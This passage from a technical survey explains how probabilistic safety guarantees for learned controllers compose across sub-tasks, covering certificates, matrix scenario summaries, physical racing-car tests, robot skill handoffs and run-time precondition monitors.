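The labyrinth had 1,600 states and 12 sub-tasks, and each action had a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. The shortest route went straight down through the lava rooms and used four sub-tasks. By 600,000 training steps, the program required two of these to succeed every time and the other two to succeed with probability 0.97. The 0.97 is rounded, since the four probabilities must multiply to at least 0.95, which requires about 0.975 for each of the two.

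The sub-task for the upper lava room had used up its training budget at 800,000 steps with a success rate of only 0.88, so no plan through that room could reach the required 0.95. The program switched to a longer route around the lava with five sub-tasks, each required to succeed with probability 0.99, which is just enough because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The system met the overall requirement after fewer than two million training steps. A single network trained for the whole task took about 30 million, but Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the single network was not given the entry and exit conditions.

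The extended paper, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), repeated the experiment with a robot that sees only a small image of its surroundings. The controller for the upper lava room reached a success rate of 0.94, but the predicted rate for the whole route was 0.91, so the program again chose the detour. In a version with continuous motion, where the task is to roll a ball through the labyrinth, the divided system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single network hadn't met it after more than 13 million.

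Neary and colleagues also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them one after another. The first required 150,000 training steps for three sub-tasks. In the second, the program reused two of those controllers and trained one new one. In the fourth, all the controllers came from earlier labyrinths, and before the system had taken any steps there, the program predicted that it would meet the 0.95 requirement.

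The theorem behind that prediction requires a controller's success probability from its worst entry state, but the 300 test runs start from random entry states and so measure an average. If a controller always failed from 1% of its entry states and always succeeded from the rest, the measured success rate would be about 0.99, but the worst-case probability would be 0. In the experiments, the predictions closely matched the success rates measured for the whole system, so the averages were good enough to plan with, though they are still estimates and not proofs.

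### Certificates for the edges of a task graph

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves the success probability of each sub-task instead of estimating it. It specifies tasks in SpectRL, a language that combines reach-avoid problems in sequence or as alternatives. Each task corresponds to a graph without cycles, whose vertices are regions of the state space and whose edges are reach-avoid problems from one region to another. The system completes the task if it follows a path from the start vertex to the target vertex and stays safe on the way.

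For each edge, a learning algorithm produces a controller together with a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. This is a certificate V for systems with random disturbances, with constants λ > 1 and ε > 0, that satisfies four conditions:

- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 everywhere in the starting region;
- V is at least λ everywhere in the unsafe region;
- from every state outside the target where V is at most λ, the expected value of V after one step is at least ε lower.

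These conditions limit the probability of failure. V behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most 1 euro, can't go into debt, and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler's expected money never exceeds 1 euro, so the probability of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20. Similarly, the system enters the unsafe region with probability at most 1/λ. It also can't stay outside the target forever, because V would have to keep falling on average and would eventually become negative. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

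Žikelić and his colleagues prove a stronger bound from the same certificates. They show that V can also satisfy a multiplicative condition, under which its expected value after one step is at most γ times its current value, for some γ below 1. Since the motion is continuous in the state and V can't jump arbitrarily far in one step, V takes a minimum number of steps to rise from 1 to λ, and each of those steps makes the rise less likely.

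As an invented example of how much this helps, let λ = 20 and γ = 0.99, and suppose V can rise by at most 0.1 per step. V then takes at least 190 steps to climb from 1 to 20. V at step t divided by γᵗ still doesn't rise on average, but it is at least 20/0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 135 when the system becomes unsafe. The failure probability is therefore at most 1/135, or 0.0074, instead of 0.05.

The difference between the two bounds is large on long paths. Each edge ends in the region where the next one starts, and the next edge's bound holds from every state in that region, so the success bounds along a path multiply. Over fifty edges, the simple bound of 0.95 per edge gives a guaranteed success probability of 0.077, while the stronger bound gives about 0.69.

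The algorithm works forward through the graph and learns a controller for an edge only when it needs one. Žikelić and colleagues tested it on Stochastic Nine Rooms, a navigation problem with random disturbances. They report that it solved complex tasks with formal guarantees, and that dividing the tasks into simpler ones was necessary.

The proofs require a bounded state space and a known model of the motion, which may be nonlinear, but they cover runs of unlimited length. Testing can't do that directly, because watching a run for a finite time can't show that it will never reach the target.

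### Summarising a scenario with a matrix

A certificate requires a formula for how the system behaves, and none exists for a camera looking at a taxiway. Watson and colleagues therefore replace the camera and its neural network with a table of probabilities taken from test data.

Suppose a test set contains 200 images taken when an aircraft was left of the centre line, and the network reports "left" for 190 of them and "centre" for 10. In the model, whenever the aircraft is left of the line, the network then reports "left" with probability 0.95 and "centre" with probability 0.05. A table of such probabilities, combined with the controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's motion, determines the probability of every change of state. Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each *scenario*, a stretch of the task under one kind of environmental condition, such as a particular kind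 of lighting.

They summarise a whole scenario by a matrix A and a list b. The entry of A in row i and column j is the probability that the system starts the scenario in state i and ends it safely in state j. The i-th entry of b is the probability that it fails when it starts in state i. For a scenario (A₁, b₁) followed by another (A₂, b₂), the summary is

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The system either fails in the first scenario, with the probabilities in b₁, or survives it, ends in some state and fails from there.

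#### An invented example

Take two non-error states, "on course" and "off course", and one scenario with

A = [[0.90, 0.09], [0.50, 0.45]], b = [0.01, 0.05].

An aircraft that starts on course ends on course with probability 0.90, ends off course with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. If it starts off course, it fails with probability 0.05. When the scenario runs twice from an on-course start, the probability of failure is

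0.01 + 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0235.

Treating the runs as independent, each with a failure probability of 0.01, gives 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. This is too low because the second run may start off course. Assuming the worst start for each run gives 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which is an upper bound but more than four times the true value.

#### Conditions on how likely each state is

For long sequences, Watson and colleagues add an error bound to Hoare-style statements: if the precondition P holds, the scenario fails with probability at most ε, and if it doesn't fail, the postcondition Q holds. If P and Q are the same condition, the statement applies again after every run that doesn't fail.

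In the example, a good choice for P is "the aircraft is off course with probability at most 0.15, given that it has not failed". If P holds before a run, the run fails with probability at most 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.016. If the probability of being off course is exactly 0.15 before the run, it is 0.144/0.984 ≈ 0.146 afterwards, so P still holds.

| Method, starting on course | Failure in 2 runs | Failure in 50 runs |
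|---|---|---|
| Independent runs at 0.01 each (not a valid bound) | 0.0199 | 0.395 |
| Exact composition of the matrices | 0.0235 | 0.544 |
| Condition "off course with probability at most 0.15" | at most 0.0317 | at most 0.554 |
| Worst start each time | at most 0.0975 | at most 0.923 |

After 50 runs, the condition gives almost the exact answer. It also works when the next scenario is unknown, as long as every scenario preserves it. Suppose some stretches of the taxiway have glare, with A = [[0.80, 0.17], [0.40, 0.50]] and b = [0.03, 0.10]. A single run with glare can break the 0.15 condition, so to allow any order we have to loosen it to 0.28, which both scenarios preserve. This raises the failure bound for an ordinary run from 0.016 to 0.0212, and the bound for a run with glare is 0.0496. For 45 ordinary runs and five with glare, in any order, the overall failure bound is 0.704.

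"Any order" here means an order that doesn't depend on the aircraft's state. If glare occurred only when the aircraft was off course, the 0.28 condition would provide little information about the runs with glare, and only the worst-start bound of 0.10 would be safe to use for them. The theorem for the racing car doesn't have this restriction.

Watson and colleagues applied their method to TaxiNet, a network that guides aircraft along taxiways using camera images, and to a simulated F1Tenth car with a LiDAR scanner. The method does not analyse the network's weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. But the table treats errors on successive images as independent, so an error rate of 0.05 gives three wrong reports in a row a probability of one in 8,000. If the errors come from a stain on the taxiway that stays in view, three in a row could be nearly as common as one.

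### Proofs, statistical confidence and estimates

All these methods combine their numbers by valid mathematics. They differ in where the numbers come from.

| Work | What the proof covers | What comes from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | The whole task, for the given model | Nothing |
| Žikelić and colleagues | The success bound of every edge and path, for the given model | Nothing |
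| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | The confidence that the sampled sets are correct | The reachable sets |
| Neary and colleagues | How sub-task probabilities combine | The success rate of each sub-task |
| Watson and colleagues | How scenarios combine | The behaviour of the perception network |

An estimated success rate can be turned into a lower bound that holds with a stated confidence, but this takes more data than one might expect. In 2021, Neary and colleagues suggested using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one. With 300 runs, the true rate is no more than 0.071 below the observed rate, with 95% confidence, so an observed success rate of 0.99 would guarantee only about 0.92.

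An exact calculation gives a tighter bound when every run succeeds. If a controller passes all 300 tests, its true success rate is at least 0.990 with 95% confidence. The detour in the labyrinth has five sub-tasks, and all five bounds have to hold at once. Using 99% confidence for each bound gives at least 95% confidence that they all hold. With 300 successes in 300 tests, each bound is then only 0.985, and their product is 0.926, short of the required 0.95. Reaching 0.95 would take 449 tests without a failure for each sub-task, or 2,245 in all, and the result would still describe the success rate averaged over entry states, not the rate from the worst one.

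Testing the complete system takes far fewer runs here. It always starts from the same state, and 59 runs without a failure are enough to show a success rate of at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. Dividing the task is worthwhile when several tasks share sub-tasks, as the four labyrinths did, or when some parts need no testing.

*ScenicProver* (2025) is designed for systems in which some parts need little or no testing. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes such as traffic situations. Engineers give each component an assume-guarantee contract, which may be based on tests, a proof in the theorem prover Lean or a sensor manufacturer's specification. The software combines the contracts and records which evidence supports each conclusion. In a case study of an automatic emergency braking system, the engineers relied on manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and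 laser sensors and focused their tests on the conditions that those guarantees left uncertain. This gave a stronger probabilistic guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

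## What physical cars and robots show about models and handoffs

Engineers have to measure a real car's behavior to establish that it matches the model, because a proof about the model can't show this. If they train sub-tasks separately and nobody has proved the switching condition, only trials can show whether each sub-task ends where the next one can start.

### Verified controllers on a physical car

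After their 2019 proofs for a single 90-degree corner, Ivanov and colleagues tested all twelve of their 21-ray controllers, seven of which had complete proofs, on a physical F1/10 car. The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modeled one, but it had reflective surfaces. When a laser ray glances off one, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. Each controller drove ten seven-second runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The crash counts below are sums of the published results.

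| Controllers | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG, proof complete | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, no complete proof | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3, proof complete | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3, no complete proof | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All 12 | 11 of 120 | 44 of 120 |

Uncovering the reflective surfaces quadrupled the number of crashes. Ivanov and colleagues also attribute the crashes in the covered hallway to faulty laser readings, since they could not eliminate every reflection.

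The paper concludes that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the hallway resembles the model. But in the covered hallway, the verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs and the others in 5 of 50, which is almost the same rate. This is not very surprising, because an unfinished proof doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. The runs support only the weaker claim that the car mostly drives as the model predicts when the sensor readings are good. They don't show that verified controllers are safer than the others.

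In the uncovered hallway, whether a controller crashed depended far more on its training algorithm than on whether it had a proof. The TD3 controllers crashed about as rarely as before, while the DDPG controllers crashed in 38 of 60 runs. One DDPG controller with a complete proof crashed in all ten of its runs. Both verified DDPG controllers had needed starting pieces of 0.2 centimetres instead of 0.5, which suggests that they react sharply to small changes in the scan. The difficulty of the proof may have been a better guide to how these controllers would behave than its success, though two controllers are thin evidence. Ten runs are also too few to estimate any single controller's crash rate precisely, since ten safe runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 26%.

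Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. Four controllers then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Even with this fault model, the team could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays.

One network drove each of these runs from start to finish, so they did not test a switch between modes.

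### Measuring the gap between model and machine

Such a mismatch can be handled by measuring the difference between the two systems and subtracting it from the safety margin. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) does this for the F1/10 car and an underwater vehicle. It gives each simulated run a robustness value, such as the car's smallest clearance from a wall, and summarises the values from many runs with a *risk metric*. A common one averages the worst few percent of runs, which shows rare bad cases that an overall average would hide.

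Suppose, for example, that clearance averages 0.20 metres in the worst 5% of simulated runs, and that no real run has a clearance more than 0.15 metres below its simulated counterpart's. The worst 5% of real runs then average at least 0.05 metres of clearance. If real clearance could be 0.30 metres lower than simulated, the bound would be −0.10 metres, and the simulation would no longer rule out a crash.

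For some well-behaved systems, engineers can calculate the size of the difference between the model and the real machine from the equations. For others, they have to estimate it from recorded runs of both, so the method still needs runs on the real car. The method is most useful when the difference is small. For the DDPG controller that was safe in the model but crashed in every uncovered run, the difference was at least as large as the safety margin, and the bound can't guarantee safety in such a case.

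### Putting the reflections into the model

A year later, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* instead added the reflections to the model. The model still uses the geometry of the walls to compute a scan without reflections, and a learned component then determines which rays a surface reflects.

The researchers chose a classifier for this component because a network's output changes continuously with its input. A network that produced the distances directly would pass through every value between the true distance and the 5-metre maximum, so the verifier would have to account for readings that no real scanner gives. The classifier outputs only yes or no for each ray, and the model sets every flagged ray to 5 metres.

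The training data were 115 recorded drives from the 2019 experiments. The recordings did not include the car's true position, so the researchers estimated it from the scans. They labelled a ray as reflected if its reading differed from the clean reading by more than a threshold. Their largest classifier labelled all 21 rays correctly in every scan. For the proof they used a smaller classifier, with five layers of 100 neurons, which labelled all 21 correctly in 87% of scans. The table compares real runs in the uncovered hallway with simulated runs under this smaller classifier.

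| Controller | Safe real runs | Safe simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 3 | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 3 | 0% | 29% |

The model clearly identifies the worst controller, but it overestimates safety in all four cases. The first three differences could easily be due to chance, since each real figure comes from ten runs. The last is harder to attribute to chance, because a controller that is safe 29% of the time would crash in all ten runs only about 3% of the time. The training data also included all 115 drives, leaving none for testing, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model predicts new drives.

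For the proof, they added a *denoiser*, a small network that tries to restore the clean scan before the controller sees it. They proved that the second controller in the table takes the car safely around the corner from any start in a 20-centimetre-wide range. The proof had 8,236 pieces that took an average of 10,733 seconds each, or about 24,600 hours of computing in total. The 2019 proof of a similar property for the same controller with perfect readings took about 90 hours. The two proofs used different software and machines, so the ratio of about 270 is only a rough guide to how much more computing a realistic sensor requires.

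The new proof covers the reflections that this classifier predicts in this hallway. A different hallway would need new recordings and a new proof. The researchers left testing on the physical car and modeling other vehicles for future work.

### Skills that work alone and fail in sequence

The switching condition is proved for the simulated racing car. Robots that handle household objects usually have no such proof, and several recent studies have measured what happens when these robots chain their skills. *Don't Drop the Baton* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) cites some of these studies to motivate a system called BATON.

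Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between skills run alone and in sequence in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. Their simulated robot uses vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the can" into movements. They tested seven skills separately, starting each from a clean state taken from a human demonstration, then ran the same networks in sequence on ten household tasks. Alone, the skills each succeeded in 67% to 100% of attempts, or 90 of 104 in total. In one round of full tasks, 100 of 232 skill attempts succeeded, and the robot completed one of the ten tasks.

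Even with perfect handoffs, failures would accumulate over a long task. At the pooled success rate of 87% per skill, a robot would complete about 44% of a twelve-skill plan on average before its first failure. Over three runs each, the robot completed 22%, 8% and 0% of the three twelve-skill tasks. These results are far below 44%, even though the robot could retry failed skills. But the samples are small, the mix of skills differs between the tests, and the judges used different criteria for single skills and full tasks.

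Some of these failures occur because a skill's postcondition leaves out something the next skill needs. For example, navigation to a can may count as successful when the can is in view but still out of arm's reach. Rui and colleagues attribute 35 of 130 failed attempts to navigation that stopped too far from the target. In another 37, the target was out of view or was the wrong object, and in the remaining 58 the robot failed at the grasp, placement or press itself.

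*HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that states satisfying the same postcondition can differ greatly in how well they suit the next sub-task. In its simulation, a four-fingered hand picks up a block and must hold it while the free fingers do something else, such as pressing a button. Foong and colleagues trained nine ways of grasping the block, which succeeded 95% of the time on average. According to Xu and colleagues, success on the following sub-task ranged from 0% to 78% depending on the grasp. All nine grasps satisfy "the block is in the hand", but some occupy the fingers that the next sub-task needs. Foong and colleagues therefore train a second controller from the end states of each grasp, drop the weakest grasp-controller pairs in two rounds and keep the best.

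A handoff can also fail when everything the next skill needs is in place. In *BOSS*, a set of simulated tests by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), one skill puts a potato in a bowl and the next moves the bowl. The potato doesn't make the bowl harder to move, but the network learned with an empty bowl and may fail because the image looks different. Yang and colleagues made one such change in each of 44 tasks and tested four kinds of network. Among the tasks that got worse, success fell by an average of 34% to 67% relative to the unchanged scene.

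That average overstates the effect because some tasks would get worse by chance and it doesn't count the tasks that improved. For one network, exactly half the tasks got worse. The attempt to fix the problem with more data is more informative. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 2,000 to 57,000 raised average success on the changed scenes from 25% to 31% for one network, left it at 54% for another, and lowered it from 67% to 54% and from 74% to 64% for the other two.

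The racing car's model avoids this difficulty because the car's position and heading within a known segment determine the clean scan. A box of values for the state variables therefore limits the inputs the network can receive. For a robot with a camera, the pre-region would also have to describe the contents of the bowl and anything else in view.

### Steering one skill towards the next

If a skill doesn't work from the state where the previous one ends, an engineer can change that end state. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this on a physical robot arm with a four-fingered hand, without retraining either skill.

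They collected 100 demonstrations of each sub-task. The opening states of the next skill's demonstrations serve as its starting region. The controllers are diffusion policies, which generate movements partly at random, so the same situation produces different proposals. Near the end of a skill, the robot

1. samples several short movements from the current controller,
2. predicts where each would end and measures the average distance to the nearest recorded starting states of the next skill,
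3. carries out the movement that ends closest, then repeats the procedure from the new state.

The next skill takes over once the distance falls below a threshold. A limit on repetitions stops the robot from steering forever. Tamura and colleagues ran each task 20 times with and without steering.

| Task | Sub-tasks | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube and turn it in the hand | 2 | 10% | 45% |
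| Unscrew a nut and put it in a container | 3 | 0% | 15% |
| Lift a kettle, open its lid and put it down | 3 | 5% | 20% |
| Average | | 5% | 27% |

Multiplying the success rates of the separate skills gives an expected average of 30% if nothing is lost at the handoffs, so steering removed most of that loss. The robot still failed nearly three times out of four, mainly because the skills are unreliable. The distance also covers only the position of the arm, wrist and hand, so the robot would count as ready if its fingers were in the right place but the cube had slipped.

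BATON describes its conditions in words instead of distances. A language model plans the task and records what the scene must look like before each sub-task starts. If opening a drawer has left the gripper rotated, for example, the robot turns it back before reaching for the next object. The system also considers later sub-tasks when choosing how to carry out the current one, so it can pick a grasp that leaves enough clearance to put the object into a tight space.

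On a set of 26 simulated kitchen tasks, BATON completed 63.5% of runs, compared with 46.1% for the best earlier systems. Removing any one of its three kinds of transition check reduced completed runs by a relative 39% on average. On a physical arm, BATON completed 19 of 40 runs, while a system with the same components but without these checks completed 11. This is consistent with the simulated results, but a gap of eight runs could partly be luck.

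None of these robot systems is verified. Their developers tested them on a limited number of runs and inferred the starting regions from demonstrations, trials or written descriptions, so a state inside such a region resembles states from which the skill has worked. For the racing car, there is a proof that, in the model, the car will safely reach the end of the segment from any state in the pre-region.

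### Checking preconditions while the machine runs

A machine can check at each handoff whether it is in the pre-region of the next mode. This *run-time monitoring* of a precondition can catch some errors that a proof about a model misses. If the wheels slip and the car finishes a turn too far to the left, a monitor with a good position estimate can detect that the proof for the next segment doesn't apply.

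The reachable sets allow a further check during the segment, because they contain every state the model allows from the pre-region. If the car is outside them, and the position estimate is accurate and the verification software is correct, then either the model must be wrong or the car must have started outside the pre-region.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes other monitors that do not need regions. They check for inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress in the task, without needing examples of failures to learn from. They can warn that a skill is going wrong, but the absence of a warning does not prove anything about the next skill.

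#### What a monitor can miss

A monitor's reliability depends on the accuracy of its measurements. The verified LiDAR car's entry strip is only 8 centimetres wide, so the monitor can't determine whether the car is inside it if the position estimate has a larger error. If the estimate comes from the same scanner as the controller's input, a reflection can corrupt both at once, so the monitor needs another sensor or a way to detect faulty rays.

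Passing the check also doesn't protect the car from later model errors. A car can enter the corner in the right place and still crash because a metal surface halfway round reflects its laser.

For household robots, the monitor is often another neural network. In the study by Rui and colleagues, a vision-language model judges from camera images whether a skill has succeeded. Two people reviewed 21 of its decisions that a skill had failed and agreed with 20. Approving a state that isn't ready is the more dangerous mistake, but the published audit gives no rate for it. The model also checks only once every 200 simulation steps, or about 6.7 seconds, during which a racing car at top speed would travel 16 metres.

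#### What happens when the check fails

Detecting a problem helps only if the machine can respond to it safely. When Rui and colleagues required the robot to be within arm's reach of its target, instead of just in the right area, the monitor detected more bad handoffs, reporting 35 navigation failures instead of 23. The robot made 25 more attempts to move into position, but the number of completed tasks rose only from zero to one out of ten.

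To keep the guarantee, an engineer has to treat recovery as another mode with its own proof. Its pre-region must contain the states in which the check can fail, and its post-region must lie inside the pre-region of the mode that was due to start. In the invented corridor, an extra stretch under A's controller between two B segments would work as a recovery mode, because it brings an offset of 0.20 back within the 0.15 that B allows.

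A recovery mode that moves the car back to the middle works only if there is room for the extra driving. A robot arm can often pause between sub-tasks, but the racing car is already in the next segment when the check fails. The car could stop instead, but this requires a proof that it can brake before it reaches a wall. Stopping also preserves safety but not liveness, and the same is true of repeating the recovery mode forever. The monitor on a fast machine therefore has to predict a failed handoff early enough to leave space for a correction or a stop.
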